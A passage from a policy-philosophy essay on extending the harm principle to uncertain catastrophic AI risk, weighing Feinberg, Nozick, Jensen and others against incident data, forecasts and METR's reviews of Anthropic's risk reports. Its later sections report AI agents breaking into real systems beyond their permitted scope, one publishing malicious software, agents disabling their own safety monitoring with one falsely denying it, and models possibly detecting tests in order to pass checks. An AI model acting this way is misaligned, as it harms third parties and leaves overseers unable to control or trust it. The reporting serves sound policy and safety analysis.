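The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's principle into a detailed theory of criminal law. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024) explains that he began with a presumption in favour of liberty, so that whoever proposes coercion has to justify it. Feinberg thought there was a good reason for a criminal law if it would probably prevent harm to people other than the person it restrains, and if probably nothing else would work as well without sacrificing more of other values. *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (Husak, 1995) points out that he counted as harm only setbacks to people's interests that also wrong them. A shop that loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback but is not harmed in this sense, because nobody has wronged it.

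In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg added a rule for uncertain harms. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition, but the more valuable the conduct is to the person and to others, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. A state may therefore ban private stocks of nerve gas over a much smaller chance of an accident than would justify banning fireworks, and an ambulance driver may take risks that a motorist on an ordinary errand may not. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of "clear and present danger". An AI company that expects its models to cure diseases could use this reasoning to oppose restrictions on its work.

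The rule specifies which way each factor should push the decision, but not how far. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) quotes Feinberg as leaving the comparison of conflicting interests to the legislator, "using his own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas".

Even so, the rule sometimes gives a clear answer when people know only a range for the probability. It gives none for the training run discussed earlier, because the break-even probability of about 9.1% lies inside the range of 1% to 20%. A legislator who guesses 5% should allow the run and one who guesses 15% should stop it, and the evidence doesn't favour either guess.

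If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the break-even probability falls to just under 1%. That is below the whole range, so the rule favours stopping the run, even though nobody knows the probability any better. But if the benefits are also ten times as great, the break-even probability returns to 9.1%. This matters for AI because many people who fear enormous harm from it also expect enormous benefits.

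The gravity of a harm can make up for not knowing its exact probability, but only if there is some reason to think the probability isn't negligible. If the range of possible probabilities starts at zero, the true probability might be lower than the break-even probability, which stays above zero for any catastrophe that isn't infinitely bad.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as boundaries around people and asked how small a chance of violating someone's right still counts as a violation. One possible answer is to set a limit on expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The permitted probability would then shrink as the harm grew, much as it does under Feinberg's rule.

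Nozick saw that defenders of natural rights would have trouble setting the limit. Many of them believe that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could not be higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is worth $10 million, that is a one-in-a-billion chance of death, which much ordinary driving and building would exceed.

He therefore considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they actually hurt. But he thought this would be unacceptable for acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. Someone who expects a stranger to break his arm next month will be afraid even if he knows he will be paid for the injury. The state may also stop people from taking risks when they could not pay for the damage. And if no payment could make up for an injury, a rule that permits it only with full compensation in effect forbids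 it.

Nozick added that the state may owe something to the people it restrains. If it bars an epileptic from driving, although he might never have had an accident, those who gain safety from the ban should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette with other people's heads, because this isn't an ordinary activity that he needs to live normally.

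Compensation fails for the largest AI risks. If a model killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. Smaller disasters could still bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. A project with an expected profit of $6 billion would attract the owners, even though the expected damage to everyone else would be more than eighty times the profit.

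Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too, and insurers have no record of such disasters to base premiums on. By Nozick's reasoning, the state may therefore have to stop some of these projects in advance instead of waiting to award damages. He did not settle how probable the harm would have to be. His duty to compensate the people restrained probably doesn't cover a company that has to postpone a training run, since training frontier models isn't something most people do in ordinary life. Compensating the company could still be useful, because a government that bore some of the cost of a mistaken delay would be less likely to impose one carelessly.

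### Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

If exposing people to danger already harms them, the harm principle might justify restricting an AI company before anything goes wrong. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that such exposure is a harm, because people have an interest in not being at risk. She held that whoever raises someone's chance of dying damages that interest, even if the person survives.

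Stephen Perry rejected the idea that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a factory leak exposes a thousand people to a chemical that will give ten of them cancer. As far as anyone can tell, each person has a 1% risk, but 990 of them will be as healthy as before. On Perry's view, the 1% figure describes the group and what observers know about it, and doesn't show that each member is worse off.

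John Oberdiek's account explains why risk can matter morally even if Perry is right about harm. Oberdiek held that imposing a risk can restrict people's autonomy by closing off options that would have been safe. For example, someone who hides traps in a field takes safe paths away from a person crossing it, even if that person misses every trap.

Husak doubts that the state may forbid risky conduct only if people have a right against risk. Running a school for bank robbers should be a crime, but it's hard to say whose rights the teacher violates by giving a lesson. A right against every risk would be far too strong, and a right against unreasonable risks would depend on weighing costs and benefits. If driving at 60 miles an hour on the New Jersey Turnpike is unreasonable and driving at 55 is not, safer cars could change what the right forbids. Many philosophers value rights because rights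 override such calculations. Husak concludes that the state may ban some conduct because it makes a violation of rights more likely, even though nobody has violated a right yet.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff described the wider problem in a 2012 survey of work on imposing risks. If nobody may put others at risk without their consent, almost every activity is wrong. But without any such restriction, people could risk strangers' lives and do nothing wrong as long as nobody was harmed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayenhjelm and Wolff criticize standard ethical theories for concentrating on actions whose outcomes are certain.

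AI could put everyone alive at risk, and no company can ask each person for permission. A rule of unanimous consent would let one person stop a project that everyone else wanted. But the lack of consent still counts against the company. The encyclopedia also describes Simon Caney's argument about climate change, that the people who gain most from taking the risk are not the ones most likely to suffer from it. This is partly true of AI. Ordinary users benefit, but they don't share equally in the profits, and some of the people at risk will never use the product.

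Finkelstein's view would make it easier to apply the harm principle to a risk that people agree exists, but it helps much less when they disagree about whether there is a risk. A company that thinks its training run is safe can accept that imposing risks is harmful and deny that it has imposed one. The dispute is then about whether the model has put people in danger instead of whether it will hurt them, but the evidence is the same as before. Oberdiek's view has the same difficulty, because nobody has lost a safe path if there are no traps in the field.

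The state can avoid this dispute by relying on prevention. Duff and Marshall (2015) describe a Harm Prevention Principle, under which the reason for a criminal law is that it would prevent harm. A legislator who accepts this principle doesn't have to show that exposure is itself a harm, but must still connect the conduct to a possible injury. *Criminalizing Endangerment* distinguishes being dangerous from endangering people, which means creating a significant risk of harm to them. A violent person who has not begun to act may be dangerous without endangering anyone. Similarly, a company isn't endangering people merely by having the money and staff to build a hazardous model, but it may be if it leaves such a model's weights on a poorly guarded server.

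### Jensen's amendment to the liberal principle

Karsten Klint Jensen made the connection between the two principles explicit. Jensen's *The moral foundation of the precautionary principle* (2002) treats precaution as an amendment to the liberal rule about coercion, so that the state may act before the evidence of a risk is conclusive. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The state may restrict people's actions only to prevent unacceptable harm to others.
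2. A risk of harm can be unacceptable even if science has not conclusively established it.
3. The state may therefore sometimes restrict people's actions without conclusive evidence.

Most liberals would accept the opening premise, and the conclusion follows if restricting the action would prevent the harm. It is harder to say when an unproven risk is unacceptable. Jensen thinks the liberal tradition has serious trouble answering this, but that irreversible harm and people's general fear of harm are reasonable grounds for precaution.

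The argument from irreversibility is the better of the two. Compensation and later reforms can correct some mistakes, but they can't bring back the dead. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when people are uncertain and may learn more later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a country that can keep a rain forest and decide later how to use it, but would permanently lose almost every other use by cutting it down. Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to undo because anyone may copy them, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later.

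Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Greenhouse gases, for example, accumulate while governments delay action. So irreversibility supports restraint only when the restraint is easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent.

The argument from fear is less convincing. Fear is unpleasant and may change how people live, so it is a harm. But people can be frightened of something harmless. If public fear were enough to justify restraint, a government could gain the power to restrict an activity by frightening people about it. Fear might justify giving the public reliable information or requiring a company to explain its plans, but it's a poor reason to stop the company when there is no other evidence against it.

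Jensen also thinks it is unclear when other considerations should override irreversibility and fear. The European Commission, whose account of precaution was Jensen's starting point, tried to limit the principle by requiring proportional measures. In its 2000 communication, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites, the Commission wrote that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". A European Union court has similarly ruled that protecting health, safety and the environment takes precedence over economic interests. Jensen suspected that, in the last resort, the Commission was covertly weighing expected costs and benefits. That would have been hard to avoid, because giving safety precedence doesn't settle how much evidence of danger is enough. An official who requires more evidence for an expensive measure than for a cheap one is already weighing costs.

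### Petrenko and McArthur's move from probability to plausibility

Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur went further in 2011. They argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a state may have to act against a grave harm even when nobody can assign it a probability. Their argument has these steps:

1. The state may take proportionate measures against a harm that is severe, probable and not voluntarily accepted by the people who would suffer it.
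2. The more severe the harm is, the less probable it has to be.
3. For extremely severe harms, probability becomes almost irrelevant as long as the harm is scientifically plausible.
4. Being unable to assign a probability therefore does not excuse the state from acting against such a harm.

The harm principle alone can't establish that the state has a duty to act. But the weaker conclusion that the state *may* act would be enough to extend Mill's principle.

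The argument is weakest where it moves from requiring less probability to requiring hardly any. A plausible harm might still be too unlikely to meet a low requirement. In the earlier example, a catastrophe valued at −1,000,000 had a break-even probability of about one in 10,000. Some scientists might describe a plausible route to that catastrophe whose real chance was one in a million. That route would pass David Resnik's test of plausibility, discussed earlier, because even a threat that is almost certain never to happen can pass it.

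Plausibility can replace a numerical probability only if the evidence makes a negligible chance hard to believe. Demonstrating each main step towards the harm might meet this standard, though an analogy with an earlier accident usually won't. Suppose testers find that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, that a novice can follow its instructions, and that the company's safeguards often fail to stop such requests. Nobody could calculate the probability of an epidemic from these findings, since it would also depend on whether anyone wanted to cause one. But the findings would make a chance as low as one in a million hard to believe.

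Johnson and colleagues discuss a more familiar case from public health, that of healthy people who carry drug-resistant germs and might pass them on. Some writers argue that the harm principle can justify monitoring these carriers, keeping them out of certain jobs or even quarantining them. A doctor may not know how likely a particular carrier is to infect anyone, but a test has found the germ in that person. A government would need a much stronger argument to quarantine everyone who might carry a resistant germ.

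### How a limit on power can become a licence

Petrenko and McArthur still require that a danger be scientifically plausible. Without a condition like this, extending the harm principle to uncertain dangers could defeat Mill's purpose of limiting the state, because officials can imagine a grave harm that might follow from almost any activity.

Husak finds the danger even in the ordinary version of the principle that covers risks. He argues that adding the words "or risks harm" to Feinberg's rule expands the state's authority "exponentially". A law against leaving school early would seem to violate the harm principle, because a teenager who drops out mainly hurts his own prospects. But someone could argue that dropouts are more likely to hurt other people, and the law would then satisfy the principle. If the gravity of a harm can also make up for a lack of probability, an official could justify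 the law by saying that one dropout might do something terrible, without showing that dropouts commit more crimes.

Santa Clara University's *Six approaches to making ethical decisions in cases of uncertainty and risk* describes a rule that nobody should take a risk if the harm is unacceptable and its probability is above zero. A government could use this rule to close a chemistry class because one pupil might someday make a nerve agent. It could also close a rival party's newspaper because an article might eventually lead to a war. The rule would prohibit nearly everything, so officials would have to choose where to enforce it and could target activities they already disliked.

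Something similar happened to the harm principle in the 1980s and 1990s, when, according to Harcourt, American campaigners stopped calling certain activities immoral and started calling them harmful. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Mayor Richard Daley defended the closures as a way to protect home values, children and the quality of life, and denied that they were meant to bring back prohibition. In New York, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani justified a campaign against graffiti and begging by arguing that minor disorder leads to serious crime. Other campaigners used harm arguments against pornography and gay bathhouses.

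Harcourt concluded that the harm principle had collapsed "under the weight of its own success". It used to exclude some laws because nobody could show that the conduct they banned hurt others. Once people could make a serious argument about harm against practically any conduct they disapproved of, the principle excluded very little, and it didn't help in comparing the harms on each side. Holtug (2002) makes a related point in *The harm principle*, arguing that if any bad effect on a person counts as harm, the principle won't protect liberty enough.

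A defender of the principle could reply that people should check the facts more carefully. Harcourt took this reply seriously, and his own work had questioned the evidence that minor disorder causes serious crime. But he thought facts alone could not rescue the principle, because whether something counts as a harm often depends on people's values. Someone who thinks pornography degrades women and someone who thinks it is mainly a matter of free expression can agree about its effects but disagree about whether they are the kind of harm the law should prevent.

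Disagreement about what counts as harm is less of a problem for an amendment that covers only mass death or something comparably grave, since people can agree that an epidemic is harmful without agreeing on a theory of harm. Most of the disagreement about AI catastrophes is about whether they could happen and what it would cost to prevent them, so evidence can do more to resolve it than it could in the debates about bars and pornography. But the amendment also relaxes the standard of evidence. If it relaxes the standard too far, the state can justify restrictions by invoking a harm that everyone fears while hardly having to show that the harm could happen.

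The amendment would leave other safeguards in place. *Harm Principles* argues that satisfying a harm principle isn't enough to justify coercion, because a coercive law must also be public and clear, apply only to future conduct, respect basic rights and come from a legitimate authority. These requirements would stop a minister from secretly ordering one unpopular company to close, but not a legislature from openly passing a clear law against an imaginary danger. Only the amendment's evidence requirement could protect against such a law.

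### Whether high stakes lower the standard of evidence

J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, the same Peterson who argued that precaution is incoherent, see a special difficulty in saying how much evidence is enough. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, they ask readers to imagine some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down, killing ten people in one case and ten billion in another. It seems absurd to require equally strong evidence in both cases before taking precautions.

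But if the standard of evidence depends on how bad the damage would be, somebody has to judge the damage. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who disagrees with Carter and Peterson, repeats their example of a company that wants to build a road in Alaska and a regulator that fears the road will wipe out a species of salmon. The company and the regulator will judge the loss of the salmon differently, so they will disagree about how much evidence the regulator needs. Carter and Peterson argue that the precautionary principle must therefore include a rule about whose interests count. They think that choosing one side would be unfair, and that averaging everyone's views would produce a standard that hardly changed with the actual damage.

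In *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, Steglich-Petersen replies that any rule that takes account of costs and values has this problem. Governments settle such conflicts through politics, and once they have decided how much the salmon matter, they don't need to decide separately whose interests set the standard of evidence. Carter and Peterson answer that their difficulty is about how to formulate the principle, not how to apply it. Steglich-Petersen's reply is stronger where the harm is catastrophic. Road builders and environmentalists may disagree about salmon, but they agree that ten billion deaths are far worse than ten, and any sensible average of their views would reflect that.

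High stakes do not make weak evidence stronger. The philosophical theories that inspired this debate are about knowledge. Suppose a sign says the bank opens on Saturdays. According to these theories, reading the sign may be enough for you to know that the bank will be open if little depends on it, but may not be enough if someone's life does. On this view, high stakes make it harder to know that an AI model is safe, but they don't give anyone a reason to believe that it is dangerous.

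A regulator can therefore restrain a company without exaggerating the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Stephen John's view that different standards of evidence suit ordinary science, which aims at truth, and regulatory science, which aims mainly to avoid harm. This partly answers Harris and Holm's worry that precaution distorts people's beliefs, because a regulator can believe that a catastrophe is unlikely and still think it likely enough to act on. By the same reasoning, though, if a long ban could lead to millions of deaths, the regulator should not demand conclusive evidence of that either.

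#### Doubts about a very small risk

Carter and Peterson raise another puzzle about risks small enough to ignore. Suppose a developer estimates that the chance of its model escaping control is one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong. If they multiply one in a million by the 90% chance that the reasoning is right, the risk wrongly appears to get smaller because they doubt the estimate.

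Steglich-Petersen proposes calculating the probability that the activity is safe. Doubt about the estimate then lowers that probability, as it should. He thinks the change is natural because many versions of the precautionary principle require the company to show that its activity is safe. Carter and Peterson find this arbitrary, since a rule about who must provide the evidence doesn't determine how to combine probabilities.

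Carter and Peterson seem right about that, but a less arbitrary solution is to account for how large the risk would be if the developer's reasoning were wrong, which neither multiplication does. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about estimates of the danger from particle colliders. If the chance of escape given faulty reasoning is 1%, the overall chance is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the developer's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the developer has made a mistake.

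When a risk estimate is in doubt, the real risk could be higher or lower. Steglich-Petersen imagines reading that there is an 80% chance of thunderstorms in Baltimore and then wondering whether the forecast was for Chicago. But if the estimate is one in a million, the real chance can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. So a regulator shouldn't dismiss a catastrophic risk because of a tiny estimate unless the method behind it is extremely reliable. An unreliable estimate isn't enough to justify stopping a company, though, because a flaw in the argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger.

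### The narrowest amendment that survives

An amendment that keeps the harm principle's purpose has to be narrower than Petrenko and McArthur's. It would allow the state to restrain conduct without a reliable probability of harm only under these conditions:

- The harm would be grave and irreversible, no compensation could make up for it, and it would fall on people who had not consented to the risk.
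- There is evidence about this activity, or about one very like it, for each main step by which it could cause the harm, and the evidence makes a negligible chance hard to believe.
- The restraint is the lightest one likely to block that route, and there is no equally good evidence that it would cause a comparable harm.
- The restraint ends after a fixed time unless the state can justify it again with the evidence then available.

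The limit to grave harm excludes most of the laws that Harcourt describes, and the evidence condition excludes the chemistry class, because nobody has evidence that a particular lesson is leading to a nerve agent. The requirement to hold the dangers of restraint to the same standard comes from Steel. The time limit makes the restraint easier to reverse, as irreversibility arguments require, and prevents the state from turning a temporary lack of knowledge into a permanent ban.

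If testers had made the findings about germs described earlier, the state could delay the model's release until the company fixed its safeguards, even though nobody could estimate the chance of an epidemic. It could not use those findings to stop the company from training an unrelated model with no ability in biology.

The amendment stays close to Mill, who already asked for grounds rather than a number, on the reading of "definite risk" defended earlier. Jensen called precaution a "clarifying amendment" to the harm principle, and this version is mostly a clarification, although it covers catastrophes Mill never considered. The amendment applies only to serious restraints on liberty. The state could still act on much weaker evidence to require a company to keep records or report accidents, as with Mill's poisons register.

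Under the amendment, the state may act too late to prevent a harm that comes without warning. If the first sign that developers could lose control of a model was that they had lost it, nobody could show the steps leading to that loss in advance, and the company would be allowed to continue. Someone who thinks such a danger is likely will find this intolerable. But if the state could act without evidence for any of the steps, it could use the same power against any activity for which someone had imagined a disaster.

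## What is measured and what is unknown about frontier AI

The amended harm principle requires evidence for each main step towards a harm, and the amount of evidence varies greatly between AI dangers. AI agents have already broken into real organisations' computers, and testers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular exercise. For human extinction there are only estimates, and those made by informed people differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

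### Agents that broke into real systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

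In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register an account. It first tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

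In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were. Anthropic's researchers then restarted the model at various points in the exercise and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

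The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and Anthropic found no sign that they were concealing their actions or pursuing goals beyond the task. But accidental internet access doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

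Other developers have had similar trouble. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026), but the government did not learn of the breach until September. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

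### Software flaws and deliberate misuse

Models have also become good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, as the first model that could find large numbers of severe flaws automatically. In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) covered the hurried repair. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The ability to find such flaws is well established, but the damage in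 this case was much smaller than many people had feared, and the same ability let defenders repair the flaws.

Criminals and spies use models too. Smith (2025) reported on what Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. These cases prove that people attempt such misuse, but how often they do is unknown, because a company can count only the attempts it detects.

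### How far a measured rate reaches

A regulator estimating a probability from this record has to choose a denominator. Anthropic found three of its incidents among about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or roughly one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents of that severity in all, or about one in 120 million. When its researchers rebuilt a misconfigured exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. All three rates are correct, but they describe different situations. The lowest is reassuring only if most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model a real opportunity to do harm, and probably most of them did not.

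Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had a rate of about 30% in the same rebuilt exercise, which is some evidence of improvement. However, they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Some forecasts are still well supported. Agents entered other systems without permission so often in one year that it would be surprising if none did so in the next. A company could also give a defensible range for how often a given model misbehaves in a given kind of test, provided that the conditions stay the same. The uncertainty in both forecasts is bounded. But nobody can extend such estimates from incidents like a stolen password to a disaster that kills thousands of people, since no such disaster is in the record.

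Biological weapons are a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. More recently, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons (full statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). There is evidence that models may help people make biological weapons and that some people may want that help, but no evidence of a finished weapon.

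A regulator could have fair evidence about each step toward a catastrophe and still be unable to say whether the overall probability is above or below any plausible break-even probability. Suppose that between one and a hundred people a year try to make a pandemic germ with a model's help, that between 0.1% and 10% of them get past the safeguards, and that between 0.1% and 10% of those succeed. These figures are invented, but none is absurd. Multiplying the low ones gives one epidemic in a million years, and multiplying the high ones gives one every year.

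### Surveys and forecasts of extinction

With extinction, people mostly skip the steps and estimate the result. The most careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave estimates and tried to persuade each other. They were asked, among other things, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of each group gave these answers:

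| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the change in wording doubled the median estimate.

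Neither exercise estimates how much a particular restriction would reduce the danger, which is what a legislator needs to know. An expert may also give a low estimate of the danger because she expects governments to act. Similarly, if a large asteroid were heading for Earth and everyone expected a spacecraft to deflect it, forecasters would give a low probability of impact, but that would not justify cancelling the spacecraft.

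### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

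Forecasters can estimate an event's probability from how often similar events have occurred, but extinction from AI is unique in Knight's sense. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and the estimate depends on which comparison they choose.

The forecaster can instead deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, but for few other catastrophes. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often an impact larger than any on record would occur. They can then use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI progress, company behaviour and government policy combine.

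That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found that the tournament's participants explained their estimates with much the same speculation anyone might offer. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, also encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster unsure whether the probability of a disaster is 0.01% or 1% has a reason to report the higher figure.

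Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word such as "negligible", which is also an estimate but means very different things to different readers. Numbers make it easier to find out why people disagree, since each side can say which earlier event would change its estimate and by how much. Forecasters have also done well on events that looked unique. In December 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles denying there would be a war. Russia invaded on 24 February.

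The example is impressive, but it doesn't carry over to extinction, because states have invaded their neighbours many times, satellites could photograph the Russian troops, and the outcome was known within weeks. The reply is stronger on communication. A minister is better off hearing that experts' estimates range from 0.25% to 12% than hearing that experts are "concerned", as long as she understands that these are opinions and the true risk could lie outside the range.

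Unreliable estimates are also a problem for people who oppose restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject policies that restrict AI development, and say such policies are likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate that risk, nobody can be confident about what raises it. The objection seems right, because a claim that a policy would make extinction more likely also needs grounds, and there are no past examples of superhuman AI, restricted or unrestricted, to draw on.

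Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related complaint, that they examine why people might overestimate the danger but ignore why people might underestimate it. They think those who want to limit others' freedom must justify their figures, because a liberal state should not coerce anyone based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Mill would have found this view agreeable. But it concerns who must produce the evidence, and it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

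### Whether a short-term record helps

If nobody can check the reasoning behind an estimate, one might still trust forecasters who have been right before. Short-range forecasting is a real skill, and AI programs now have it too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI programs by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

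A forecaster's track record reveals very little about how well they estimate tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher logarithmic score. Their methods differ on only about one event in a hundred, and the average difference in score on those events is small compared with the chance variation in their scores on the rest.

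That figure is too high for people who answer the same questions, as they do in a tournament. Their luck on the other 99 questions is the same and cancels out, so about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still far more than anyone is likely to answer.

Forecasters can also have a poor record on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term predictions. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. This is a reason not to assume that errors about AI are always alarmist. It doesn't prove that their estimates of extinction risk were too low, since faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

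Short-term forecasting is most useful for the early steps of a feared catastrophe. A good forecaster may be able to predict when a model will first complete a certain hacking task without help, and everyone will soon know whether the prediction was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts if the milestone is well defined and relevant outside the test. A regulator could use them to decide when to investigate more closely, without treating them as an estimate of the probability of extinction.

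### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers know their models far better than outside forecasters do, but they also lack a reliable number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses its conclusions in words. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low", and severe misalignment that is both hidden and general "very unlikely". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had raised one of its ratings from "very low" in February to "low". That rating covers the danger that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it. The company attributed the change to the break-ins.

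METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

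If a method would rate a risk as low even when it was high, a low rating is no evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic's case against hidden, general misalignment shows how this could happen. It rests on four arguments, from experience with earlier models, from deliberately bad training runs, from the way these models were trained, and from tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each argument, at most, that such misalignment is "unlikely". Several weak arguments can support a strong conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model had a 30% chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks failed independently, it would get past all four less than 1% of the time. But the figure might be close to 30% if the model got past each check because it could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report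 that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The judgment that models are not yet capable enough has better support, because testers can watch a model fail at a task. But it applies only to the models they tested, so it gives a government little evidence about the model a company is asking to train next.

METR's other reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later tests. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's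 models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the pace of AI progress before AI began to speed it up, and had judged that its models were still below it.

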